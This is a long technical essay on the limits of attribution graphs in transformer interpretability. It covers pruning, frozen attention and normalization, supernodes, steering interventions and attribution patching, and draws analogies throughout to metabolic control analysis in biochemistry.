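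Sometimes one step does have most of the control. LibreTexts' *The Flux Control Coefficient* describes a 2014 study of aerobic glycolysis, in which cells, especially cancer cells, turn glucose into lactate even when they have oxygen. The researchers inhibited individual enzymes with drugs and tracked lactate production with a carbon isotope. GAPDH, an enzyme halfway along the pathway, had the most control. Several of the supposedly rate-limiting steps had negative coefficients, so increasing those enzymes would reduce lactate production.

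### Heads that take over from one another

Transformers can be just as insensitive to the loss of one component. When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads that copy "Mary" in GPT-2 Small, other heads that had contributed little, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the name. Researchers now call this kind of compensation the hydra effect. Changes in the normalization scale can look like it, but later experiments that accounted for the scale still found heads that responded to the removal of others.

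Suppose that head *A* adds 3 to a logit. Head *B* adds nothing, but it would add 2.4 if *A* were missing.

| Heads removed | Change predicted by the graph | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | −3 | −0.6 |
| *B* | 0 | 0 |
| *A* and *B* | −3 | −3 |

The graph correctly attributes the logit to information that *A* copied, and pruning removes nothing that contributed on this prompt. But the graph doesn't show that the model would have produced nearly the same logit without *A*. Removing one head at a time is also misleading, since it makes *A* look minor and *B* irrelevant. Only removing both shows that the logit depends on the pair.

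Kamath and colleagues' "Aunt Sally" experiment helps separate compensation from division of labor. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they had to alter fewer than half as many heads, so more than half of the heads altered without freezing were needed only because other heads could respond. The rest presumably shared the copying, which freezing doesn't change. Judging by these rough numbers, a circuit found with frozen attention can be less than half the size of the one a researcher would have to disable in the original model. Kamath and colleagues left a closer study for future work.

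Freezing attention can also hide compensation in experiments meant to check a graph. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Its graph contains one path from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from features for Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features at the start of each path in turn. Both interventions had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a smaller one on the other path, which suggests that the paths work in parallel and that neither takes over when the other is suppressed. However, attention was fixed in these experiments too, so no head could have compensated by attending elsewhere.

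### Supernodes

A dictionary can spread control even more thinly than the model's heads do, because it may divide one concept among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature, but no feature was active on all twelve. The features also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

Pruning can remove a large influence when it is divided among many similar features. Suppose that eight features have an influence of 0.1 each, and twenty near-duplicate features have 0.01 each. Pruning to 80% of the total influence keeps the eight and deletes all twenty near-duplicates, although together they have twice the influence of any feature that remains. If a smaller dictionary had one feature in place of the twenty, with their combined influence, pruning would keep that feature.

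Ameisen and colleagues handle split features by grouping them into supernodes. For small changes, the effects of the features in a group add, so strengthening them all by 1% has the same effect as the sum of the separate 1% changes. A biochemist can add the control coefficients of several enzymes for the same reason. But researchers normally choose the members of a supernode from a graph they have already pruned, so grouping can't restore features that were pruned because each was too weak on its own.

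The main objection is that people decide what belongs in each group. Ameisen and colleagues group features that respond to similar text, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want a group's members to promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Some members also have unrelated meanings. For example, one feature in the Michael Jordan group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

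They didn't measure how coherent the groups are, and they acknowledge that manual grouping is laborious and probably loses information. Manual grouping also makes prompts hard to compare, because a different subset of the related features may be active on each one. If suppressing a supernode has the predicted effect, the group as a whole matters, but some of its members may contribute nothing. A different grouping might also have passed the same test.

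Biochemists have tried to identify functional units by measurement. Complexes I and III are large protein groups that pass electrons along during respiration. In beef heart mitochondria, each had a control coefficient close to 1, according to *Molecular and Supramolecular Structure of the Mitochondrial Oxidative Phosphorylation System*, a review from the laboratory that did the experiments. Two separate steps can't each have nearly all the control if the coefficients add up to 1 and none is negative. The laboratory concluded that the two complexes act as one unit, in which inhibiting either part disables the whole. When the mitochondria ran on succinate instead, complex II, where succinate enters, had high control and complex III did not.

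A decade later, other researchers argued that the inhibitor used on complex I distorts the results, and a similar procedure gave them an impossible coefficient above 1. The laboratory replied that it had used a different test substance, which competes less with the inhibitor. The dispute is about the measurements, so the principle could still help with supernodes. The features in a group act in series if removing any one of them has the same effect as removing the whole group, and in parallel if each removal has only a fraction of that effect.

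### How much of the graph an output needs

Default pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes, which together carry a fifth of the influence, each contributing a little. In the acronym graph, the default setting keeps 55 nodes. Restoring the next 82 raised the completeness score by 0.13, and restoring another 99 raised it by only 0.04.

The published diagrams omit more than pruning removes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left out features that are "boring" but necessary, such as those that detect a math problem, and they didn't measure how much of the output the diagrams account for.

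In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) directly measured how many connections a model needs. They studied ten models with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters on about 5,000 passages from Wikipedia. Each edge in their graphs is what one head copies from one position to another, the output of one MLP at one position, or a step along the residual stream. The graphs contain no features. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about 5 million edges on a text of 100 tokens.

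To find a small subgraph, they started at the final state of the last token and repeatedly added the available edge that made up the largest share of its target's input. They then set every other edge to zero, ran the model and compared its predictions with the original ones.

| Share of edges kept | What the subgraph reproduces |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Very little |
| About 0.1% | The most likely next token |
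| About 1% | The top 40 to 60% of the probability |
| Above 1% | The rest, with each further gain requiring many more edges |

The 0.1% subgraph, called the minimal core, consists mostly of edges in the early and early-middle layers. Attention accounts for over 99% of all possible edges but only about half of those in the core. Beyond 1%, the added edges come increasingly from attention and later layers. The core is also fairly stable across passages. For two random passages, about half of the components that appear in either core appear in both.

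Deleting a subgraph gave different results from keeping it. When Kervadec and colleagues deleted only the top-ranked attention and MLP edges, up to about 0.01% of the graph, the predictions barely changed. The model apparently didn't need the edges ranked most important as long as the rest of the graph remained. Deleting larger subgraphs caused large errors.

The models also needed more edges when their next-token predictions were less certain, though the correlation was weak, at 0.22 on average. They needed fewer when the predicted word was common. A pruning threshold that works for an easy prediction may therefore remove too much from a difficult one.

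Kervadec and colleagues suggest 0.1% as a rule of thumb for the smallest circuit that can represent a model's processing faithfully. Their method chooses edges by size rather than measured effect, so a better search might find smaller subgraphs that work equally well. The 0.1% also can't serve directly as a threshold for attribution graphs, because one edge in Kervadec and colleagues' circuits can carry the effects of many features.

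### Noise or shared control

The many small contributions that pruning removes could be noise. Millions of features read from and write to the same residual stream, so almost any two of them have some connection. Ameisen and colleagues found strong virtual weights even between features that are never active together, which they call interference. Many of the weak edges on a given prompt may also be accidental. The minimal core also supports this reading, since a thousandth of the edges is enough to determine the next token.

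Biochemistry gives some support for discarding weak components. Control can be shared unevenly, and some enzymes have none. *'Slave' metabolites and enzymes. A rapid way of delineating metabolic control* (2000) identifies one reason. If a substance affects the rate of only one enzyme, that enzyme can control nothing except the substance's concentration. The outflow enzyme in the earlier substrate cycle is an example. De Atauri and colleagues used simulated pathways to test how well control coefficients can identify the enzymes behind a change in metabolism. Excluding enzymes with low coefficients, and using averaged coefficients for the rest, greatly improved the results. But they excluded enzymes by their effect on the whole system, whereas pruning excludes features by their influence in a graph that omits effects through attention and normalization, so a feature with a low score could still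 have considerable control.

Alternatively, the model's output may be controlled by many small contributions acting together. A hundred enzymes with a coefficient of 0.01 each would together control a flux completely, and a threshold of 0.02 would delete all of them. In experiments by Kervadec and colleagues, reproducing the model's full set of probabilities took far more than 1% of its edges, so the edges outside that 1% do affect the output. Some of the error from keeping only 1% may come from the method, since setting the other 99% to zero puts the model in a state it never normally reaches. However, Kervadec and colleagues got consistent results with a gentler way of removing attention edges.

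Whether small contributions matter depends largely on whether they have the same sign. Suppose pruning removes 10,000 contributions of size 0.001 to the gap between two logits. They will typically add up to about 0.1 if their signs are random, but to 10 if their signs are all the same. Influence scores ignore signs, so they can't distinguish these cases, but a researcher can add up the discarded edges into the two logits with their signs intact. A sum near zero would support treating those edges as noise for that prompt. It wouldn't show that they are unimportant under an intervention, which could change only some of them.

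The two readings can both be right about the same graph. If the top token leads by a wide margin, the small contributions may not affect which token ranks first but still determine whether its probability is 60% or 80%. If two tokens are nearly tied, small contributions that sum to only 0.1 could change which one ranks first.

### Features that something else switched off

Even without pruning, a feature can be missing from an attribution graph because the graph normally shows only active features. An inactive feature can still matter if something prevented it from becoming active. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that it suppresses when it recognizes a person or a question. Explaining why the model invented an answer requires knowing why these features stayed off, but the graph doesn't contain them.

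Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the general context and −4 from features for a known name, and is active only when its total input exceeds 1. Its total input is −1, so it is off. Without the name, its activation would be 3. If each unit of activation lowers the logit of a confident answer by 0.5, recognizing the name raises that logit by 1.5. The graph shows none of this effect, because the effect passes through a feature whose activation is zero.

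Unfreezing attention and normalization wouldn't solve this problem. If the name features become 1% weaker, the total input to the "can't answer" feature rises only from −1 to −0.96, so the feature stays off. The name features' control coefficient for this route is therefore zero, even though removing them would change the answer. Inhibition does appear in the graph when its target is active or is an output. In the Michael Jordan example, the basketball features have negative edges to the logit for "football".

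Looking at many texts at once doesn't easily reveal suppressed features either. To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature *i* to feature *j* by a measure of how often the two are active together:

$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the texts. If *i* always switches *j* off, the product $a_i a_j$ is zero on every text. The score is then zero no matter how strong the inhibition is, so the filter removes the connection along with the interference.

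Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters, but a dictionary contains tens of millions of features. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", a name the model has no information about, and examining the features active on at least one of the two. This works when someone can think of a suitable second prompt.

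They also suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the example, removing the name features would activate the "can't answer" feature. But if two separate groups each contributed −4, its total input would be −5, and removing either group would still leave the input at −1. The feature would stay inactive, and the search would miss it, unless both groups were removed together.

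## How far from the original state does the linear picture hold?

Attribution graphs and control coefficients both describe how a network responds to small changes from one state. Researchers usually want to predict the effects of larger changes, such as removing a feature or doubling the amount of an enzyme.

If a linear prediction has the wrong slope at the original state, it misses even tiny changes by a fixed percentage. Freezing normalization scales and attention patterns causes this error. If the slope is right but the true response curves, the percentage error grows with the size of the change. Attribution graphs have both problems, while metabolic control analysis has only the second.

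### What metabolic control analysis assumes

*Studies on the Control of Time-Dependent Metabolic Processes* (Acerenza, 1991) lists the theory's traditional assumptions: the steady state is stable, one enzyme catalyzes each reaction at a rate proportional to the enzyme's concentration, and the changes are small, or strictly, infinitesimal.

The closer the pathway is to a point where its behavior switches, the smaller a change must be for the linear picture to hold. Suppose a substance *S* speeds up its own production, with an elasticity of 0.9, instead of slowing it. If the other two elasticities in Sauro's formula are 1, the response of *S* to the supply is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so 1% more supply raises *S* by about 10%. At an elasticity of 0.99, the formula predicts that 1% more supply will double *S*, but the elasticities would change long before *S* doubled. At 1 the formula divides by zero,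 and above 1 the steady state is unstable because any extra *S* increases production more than consumption.

### Large changes in the two-enzyme pathway

The two-enzyme pathway's response curves even though it has no such switching point. With the first enzyme at 4, the flux is $J = 40e_2/(4 + e_2)$. The second enzyme starts at 1 with a control coefficient of 0.8, so a straight line predicts that doubling it will raise the flux by 80%, but the actual increase is 67%. As the second enzyme increases, *S* falls and control shifts to the first enzyme. After a tenfold increase, the second enzyme's coefficient is only 0.29.

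Biochemists often extrapolate with a constant control coefficient instead of a constant slope. *Integrating systemic and molecular levels to infer key drivers sustaining metabolic adaptations* gives the formula

$$\Delta \log J \approx C\,\Delta \log e,$$

which means that multiplying the enzyme by *f* multiplies the flux by $f^{\,C}$. The table compares both predictions with the real flux, as multiples of the original.

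| Second enzyme multiplied by | Real flux | Constant slope | Constant control coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 1.1 | 1.078 | 1.080 | 1.079 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 6.3 |

Either prediction is good enough for any practical purpose when the change is 10%, but neither can be right for a tenfold change, because the first enzyme limits the flux to five times its original value no matter how much of the second enzyme there is.

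Curvature also distorts measurements of control. An experimenter who divided the percentage changes would get a coefficient of 0.67 after doubling the second enzyme, but 0.89 after halving it. *Predictive sulfur metabolism* describes this as an obstacle to applying the theory to real experiments, which usually involve large changes. In *Tobacco 'antisense' lines with a stepwise reduction in Rubisco*, the slope likewise gets steeper as researchers remove an enzyme in steps.

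In 1993, Small and Kacser published a theory of large changes. They introduced a deviation index, which *Control of redox potential in a novel continuous bioelectrochemical system* uses to study how a bacterium responds to changes in its surroundings. For an enzyme, the index is

$$D = \frac{\Delta J}{\Delta e}\cdot\frac{e^{r}}{J^{r}},$$

where $e^r$ and $J^r$ are the enzyme amount and flux after the change. In the two-enzyme pathway, doubling the second enzyme gives 5.33 × 2/13.33 = 0.8, and a tenfold increase gives (20.57/9) × 10/28.57 = 0.8. One large experiment thus recovers the original control coefficient exactly. The same equation, solved for the new flux, is the formula used earlier to predict what happens when several enzymes increase together.

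The index is exact here because both rates depend linearly on *S*. If the second enzyme can saturate, with a rate of $16e_2S/(8+S)$, the original steady state is the same, but the enzyme's control coefficient is now 0.89. Raising this enzyme tenfold lowers *S* to 2 and raises the flux to 32, which gives an index of 0.83. The index is no longer exact, but it is much closer to the control coefficient than the 0.33 found by dividing the percentage changes. Rushing and Nanda's formula is a similar shortcut for a transformer's final normalization, since it holds for changes of any size, but nothing comparable exists for a whole transformer.

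### Disturbances that grow before they fade

Realistic metabolic networks can respond in ways that a linear model misses altogether. In *Perturbation-response analysis of in silico metabolic dynamics in nonlinear regime*, Himeoka and Furusawa (2025) studied three computer models of central carbon metabolism in *E. coli*, built by different groups. They started each model at its steady state, multiplied the metabolite concentrations by random numbers between 0.6 and 1.4, and simulated what followed. They chose this range based on their estimate that random variation in protein production causes fluctuations of several tens of percent in cells.

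Every simulation eventually returned to the original steady state, but some moved much further away first. Himeoka and Furusawa measured this by dividing the greatest distance from the steady state by the initial distance, using the logarithms of the concentrations:

$$\chi = \frac{\max_t \lVert \ln x(t) - \ln x_{st}\rVert}{\lVert \ln x(0) - \ln x_{st}\rVert}.$$

If the disturbance only shrinks, χ is 1. The distribution of χ peaked at 1 in all three models, but one model had a second peak at larger values and the other two had a broad plateau. Linearized versions of the models did not reproduce this pattern.

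They also fixed one substance at a time at its steady-state concentration, much as an attribution graph fixes a normalization scale at its recorded value. Fixing ATP or ADP, which carry energy between many reactions, weakened the response in all three models. Fixing certain other substances strengthened it, typically because they inhibit enzymes and so provide negative feedback. Sometimes fixing a concentration made the steady state unstable. Fixing a quantity can therefore make a network's responses too small or too large, even when the fixed value is correct.

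One of the models had an unstable steady state as originally published, so Himeoka and Furusawa had to hold a concentration constant and remove an inhibition before they could use it. Control coefficients calculated at the published steady state would have described a state that the model leaves after even a slight disturbance.

These results come from simulations, and they show how disturbances develop over time rather than how enzymes affect the final flux. Every run returned to its starting point, so the linear models correctly predicted the final concentrations but mispredicted how they changed along the way.

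### Perturbing the original and the replacement

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the local replacement model tracks a perturbation from layer to layer. They applied the same perturbations to both it and the original 18-layer model, then compared the effects at each later layer. They perturbed one token position at a time by altering an upstream feature, adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or adding a random vector. They consider altering upstream features the most realistic of the three.

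One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, and a normalized error of about 0.4. The normalized error is the squared length of the difference between the effects divided by the squared length of the real effect, so predicting no effect would give an error of 1. Two effects of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have an error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The reported averages are therefore consistent with the replacement getting the size about right but the direction somewhat wrong.

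The errors compounded over later layers. The direction of the predicted effect got worse gradually, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. If the predicted effect were twice as large as the real one and still 37 degrees off, the error would be 1.8, compared with 1 for predicting no effect. Replacement models built from per-layer transcoders had a lower error after one layer, but with the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster.

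Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size come from missing normalization denominators. If a perturbation adds a vector as long as the residual stream and at right angles to it, the stream becomes 1.41 times as long, so normalization shrinks the added vector to 71% of the size that a frozen scale predicts. Later layers of the replacement model receive this overestimate, and their frozen scales don't correct it. Recomputing the scales while keeping everything else fixed would test this explanation.

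The researchers froze the attention patterns in both models, so attention did not contribute to these errors. The mismatch could be larger if attention were free to change in the original model. The reported averages also don't separate errors caused by a wrong slope from errors caused by curvature. A researcher could separate them by repeating the comparison with ever smaller perturbations, since the percentage error from curvature would shrink toward zero and the percentage error from a wrong slope would remain.

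### Why steering takes such large changes

Researchers often test a graph by making changes far larger than a slope can be expected to describe. They multiply the activations of a group of features by a steering factor, where 1 leaves them alone, 0 removes them and −1 reverses their sign. A factor of −1 therefore changes each activation by 200% of its original value, and a factor of −5 changes it by 600%.

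In the acronym example, multiplying the feature group that promotes A as the second letter by −1 had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues note that this group contains one feature, while the corresponding group for D contains six, and that it acts on the output indirectly, through the features for "DA". They report that changing a model's prediction often requires multiplying features by a negative factor, and that a feature added to a prompt often needs an activation well above its usual range.

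They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Suppose a word contributes 3 to a later feature, 1 through the chosen group of features and 2 through similar features or the error terms. Removing the group leaves 2, so cancelling the whole contribution requires multiplying the group's share by −2. They also hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values over a range of layers, which limits the effect because a change can't have further consequences within that range.

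A large factor can therefore compensate for an incomplete group, but only if the response stays linear over a much wider range. A negative factor also puts the model in states it never reaches in normal use, because feature activations are never negative there. If a factor of −5 has the predicted effect, the graph probably has the direction of the influence right, but this is only weak evidence that the edge has the right size.

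### Where a transformer leaves the linear range

Thresholds are the easiest limit to calculate. Suppose a feature has a preactivation of 3 and a threshold of 1, and one source contributes 2.5 to the preactivation. A researcher can weaken the source by up to (3 − 1)/2.5 = 80% before the feature switches off. With a steering factor of −1 on the source, the preactivation falls to −2 and the activation is 0. A linear extrapolation would predict an activation of −2 and reverse the feature's effects on everything downstream. The local replacement model handles this correctly because it keeps the thresholds. The error comes from using edges measured on the original prompt after a feature has crossed its threshold.

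Attention has a less obvious limit because the softmax responds gradually at first and then steeply. In the earlier example, where two features each add 5 to the gap between two positions' attention scores, setting one feature to zero lowers the first position's weight only to 0.993. Multiplying that feature by −1 instead lowers the weight to 0.5, and multiplying it by −2 lowers the weight to 0.007. This can't explain the large factors that Ameisen and colleagues needed, since they held attention fixed, but it matters when steering the original model with attention free to change.

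When a head attends to a different token, it copies different information. If a head gives "John" a weight of 0.01 on the original prompt and 0.5 after an intervention, its contribution to every edge from "John" becomes 50 times as large. Features that were inactive on the original prompt may then become active, and the original graph has no nodes for them.

Normalization also limits how far a large change can go. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, added increasing amounts of a single neuron's output vector to the residual stream. If that vector is at right angles to the stream and *g* times as long, its share of the normalized stream is

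$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}},$$

whereas a frozen scale predicts *g*. At *g* = 0.1 the two are almost equal, but at *g* = 3 the real share is 0.95. The formula matched measurements in six model architectures to two decimal places.

Liu also found neurons whose effects the local slope misses for a different reason. One in Qwen3-4B switches the output from English to Chinese, and one in Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply instead of add. Such switches happened when the share reached about 0.3, where a frozen scale would be only 5% off, so normalization at that point isn't the main problem. These neurons have local gradients close to zero because they write in directions that have almost no immediate effect on the output but that later layers amplify. Comparing neuron activity on contrasting prompts found all four such neurons, while ranking by gradient found none.

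### Sampling more than one point

The most direct way to find the effect of a large change is to make it. In activation patching, researchers replace a component's activation with its value from a different prompt and rerun the model. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, this takes a separate run for each component, so researchers often approximate it. Attribution patching uses the slope at a single point. Integrated gradients averages the slope over several points on the straight line between the old and new activations:

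$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\,dt.$$

Here *M* is the output, *a* is the original activation and δ is the change. With enough points, the average is exact. In the two-enzyme pathway, the initial slope predicts that a tenfold increase in the second enzyme will raise the flux from 8 to 65.6. Averaging the slope at three evenly spaced points gives 27.8, close to the real value of 28.6.

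Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose instead correcting the slope's estimate for curvature by adding half of $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. This works for moderate changes but can fail badly for large ones. In the pathway, it predicts a flux of 13.1 when the second enzyme doubles (the real value is 13.3), but −38 when the enzyme increases tenfold. Zhang and Wang also offer a version that divides the change into steps and corrects each one.

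These methods were tested against activation patching. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The names task is the one with Mary and John.

| Model and task | Slope only | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
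| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |

The two methods in the last columns needed about the same amount of computation per component and were about equally accurate. Zhang and Wang didn't run integrated gradients on the largest models, where they estimate that each task would take about 25 days on one GPU. On Pythia, the change was too large for the one-step correction, as it was in the pathway, and the correction more than doubled the error.

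The remaining errors on Pythia and Gemma are harder to explain. An average over enough points should match activation patching exactly, but the error on Pythia was still about 18% with 35 points, so something other than the number of points must limit the accuracy.

Zhang and Wang also looked at where the curvature comes from. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function hardly predicted the curvature of the output with respect to that neuron (correlation 0.04), and using it to correct the estimates gave errors above 750%. Most of the error came from the way the rest of the network responds, so a researcher can't judge how far a linear estimate will hold by examining the component alone. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm doesn't make attribution patching more accurate, which fits this result if the curvature lies mainly in later attention patterns and MLPs.

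A researcher can estimate where the slope is unreliable before running any patches. Zhang and Wang do this by dividing the size of the curvature correction by the size of the slope's estimate. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest real effect but ranked 27th by slope. Its ratio was 1.32, above their suggested warning level of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia, 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half exceeded the warning level, but only 36% of the estimates above that level were that far off.

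Estimates that hold parts of the network fixed can predict the effects of large changes better than the true gradient does. *RelP* compared both kinds of estimate with the effects measured by activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the names task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for the true gradient and 0.956 for a rule that holds attention patterns and normalization scales constant. The rule also treats part of each neuron's activation function as constant, so frozen attention and normalization may not account for the whole improvement. In a separate test on Pythia-70M, the rule produced circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

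This result supports using frozen quantities to rank components, but it doesn't contradict the errors in size that Ameisen and colleagues found. Correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so a method that made every effect five times too large could still have a correlation of 1.

Activation patching is also limited, because its result depends on which activation researchers substitute. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which different replacement prompts produced different circuits for the same task. They instead compute gradients on many paraphrases of a prompt and keep the directions that the gradients share. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, the resulting rankings were about as good as, or better than, those from attribution patching. But each gradient describes only small changes, so agreement across paraphrases doesn't show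 what a large intervention would do.

Averaging the edges of attribution graphs built at several states between two prompts would reduce the error from curvature but not remove all error, because each graph would still omit effects on the quantities it freezes. Suppose that an output is the product of an attention weight and a value, and that both rise together from 0 to 1. The output also rises from 0 to 1. With the weight frozen at each state, the output's slope with respect to the value equals the weight, which averages 0.5 along the way. The averaged graphs would therefore predict half of the real change, however many states they covered.

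## Which tests separate a real mechanism from a product of the linearization?

An attribution graph can be wrong for reasons unrelated to frozen quantities. The transcoder may compute the right MLP output in a different way from the MLP, error terms may take the place of important steps, or a person may misread what a feature responds to. A failed intervention doesn't show which of these problems caused the failure, but a different test isolates each one.

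| Source of error | What goes wrong | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention or normalization | The graph omits effects that pass through them | Repeat an intervention in the original model with the quantity frozen and then free |
| Unfaithful transcoder | Features reach the right output by a route that the MLPs don't take | Freeze the same quantities in the original and the replacement, then compare their responses |
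| Error terms | Some steps have no features | Compare an intervention's effect with later MLPs fixed and free, and see whether the graph's features explain the difference |
| Human labels | A feature responds to something other than its name suggests | Try new prompts on which the label predicts a different activation |

### Tests that a graph can hardly fail

The usual test is to suppress a feature and see whether the features it points to weaken. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a direct edge is almost certain to pass this test when attention is frozen. The experiment largely repeats the original calculation, because suppressing the source removes the same decoder vectors that went into the edge weight, and the researcher measures the result with the same encoder vector.

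Suppressing a feature tests the graph only through effects two or more steps away. Suppose a graph contains a chain from feature *A* to *B* to *C* to an output token. Suppressing *A* will weaken *B* more or less automatically, but it may not affect *C* or the token. The original model has MLP neurons instead of feature *B*, and they may not respond to the changed residual stream as the transcoder would.

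Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a method called constrained patching. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and what it writes at layer 2 may help cause the MLP output at layer 3, so adding its vectors one layer at a time during a run could count its effect twice. Constrained patching instead calculates the altered MLP outputs once for a chosen range of layers and holds them fixed. If a layer-1 feature is patched over layers 1 to 5, the activation of a layer-3 feature will reflect the change, but the fixed MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 overwrite at least part of the effects that would have followed. The model computes its MLP outputs normally again only from layer 6.

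Varying where the range ends can also provide a test. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act on "DAG" mostly through intermediate features at layer 13 and beyond. The effect of suppressing them should therefore level off as the range approaches layer 13 and shrink as it extends further, because the intermediate features can no longer change in response. A prediction about where an effect fades is less likely to hold by chance than a prediction that the effect exists. In most of their case studies, however, the researchers tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect, which makes it easier to confirm a predicted effect.

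Iterative patching, the alternative to constrained patching, recalculates the features at every layer within the range, so it includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching suppresses. But the transcoder computes those effects, so within the range the method partly tests the replacement model against itself. Repeatedly encoding and decoding activations also lets errors build up.

An experiment on addition tests a more distant prediction. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, with the last digit of 6+6, but the model answered 91. The tens digit stayed the same both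 times, so the results support the separation into paths more strongly than this explanation of the last digit.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, patching from the feature's own layer to two layers later, and measured how much later features' activations changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores for the same pairs of features. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the graphs showed fairly well which features depend most on which others.

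Attention stayed frozen in this test, so it could not detect errors caused by leaving out attention effects. The normalization scales could presumably respond, since the ablations took place in the original model. The researchers compared absolute values, so a feature that rose when the graph implied a fall would not have lowered the correlation. A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the effects had the right size. And the 0.72 includes both pairs with a direct edge, which are almost sure to agree, and pairs connected only through other features. A separate correlation for the indirect pairs would be more informative.

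### Releasing one frozen quantity at a time

A better experiment is to make the same change to the original model four times: with attention and the normalization scale both frozen, with only the scale free, with only attention free, and with both free. The differences between the results measure how much of the effect passes through attention and how much through the scale.

In an invented example, the gap between two logits is 10 and the final normalization scale is 1. A feature *F* adds 1 to the gap directly. It also influences a later head, which gives 80% of its attention to a position worth +5 and 20% to a position worth −5, and so adds 3. Other components add the remaining 6. Without *F*, the head would split its attention 60 to 40 and add 1. Removing *F* also makes the residual stream 10% shorter, and for simplicity the example assumes the same reduction whether or not attention changes.

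| Attention | Scale | Gap after removing *F* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | 9 / 1 = 9 | −1 |
| Frozen | Free | 9 / 0.9 = 10 | 0 |
| Free | Frozen | 7 / 1 = 7 | −3 |
| Free | Free | 7 / 0.9 ≈ 7.8 | −2.2 |

The graph's edge predicts a change of −1, less than half the real change of −2.2. Freeing attention adds −2 and freeing the scale adds +1, so the two omissions partly cancel. A researcher who freed only the scale would see a change of 0 and conclude that *F* does nothing. Adding both corrections to the prediction gives −2. The remaining −0.2 is an interaction, because the smaller scale also magnifies the loss that came through attention. Without all four runs, a researcher would assign this −0.2 to either attention or the scale.

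A fifth run separates these errors from the transcoder's. The researcher makes the same change in the local replacement model and compares the result with that of the original model with attention and normalization frozen. If the replacement predicts −1 and the original gives −0.4, the discrepancy comes from the features or the error terms, and unfreezing attention won't fix it.

Queries and keys are computed from a normalized residual stream, so the researcher has to choose whether to use the recorded scale for them too in the run with free attention and a frozen scale. When attention is free, the measured effect also includes any compensation by other heads. That compensation belongs in the total effect because the original model would respond the same way, but it means the difference between free and frozen attention can't be attributed to one head.

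Published experiments cover parts of the design. Rushing and Nanda's last-layer ablations left only the final scale free, *Conditional Co-Ablation* compared frozen and free scales, and Kamath and colleagues compared frozen and free attention. None of these experiments tested the same change under all four conditions.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the role of attention by changing it alone. They studied how Qwen-3 models complete rhyming couplets. Shortly before the second line ends, "near end of line" features become active. On couplets that the models had originally rhymed, strongly suppressing these features reduced rhyming accuracy to below 20% in every model except the smallest. The researchers suspected that the features make heads attend to the end of the first line, where the rhyme is. They found the five heads whose attention to that position fell most under suppression, then redirected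 only those heads' attention to the start of the text, without suppressing the features. Accuracy fell far below 100%, but stayed 20 to 30 points higher than under feature suppression. The five heads' attention patterns therefore account for much of the effect, and the rest presumably goes through other heads or through what the features write directly.

### Transcoders that take another route

An attribution graph could still be unfaithful even if nothing were held fixed. For example, a cross-layer transcoder that collapses the chain of Copenhagen features may remove steps that the original model needs. The residual stream grows with depth, so a model has to keep rewriting information for later layers to be able to read it. Interrupting the chain halfway through the original model might therefore change the answer, while the cross-layer graph implies that it would not. Collapsing the chain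 does have a practical advantage, because one missing feature in a long chain can stop a researcher from tracing any further back.

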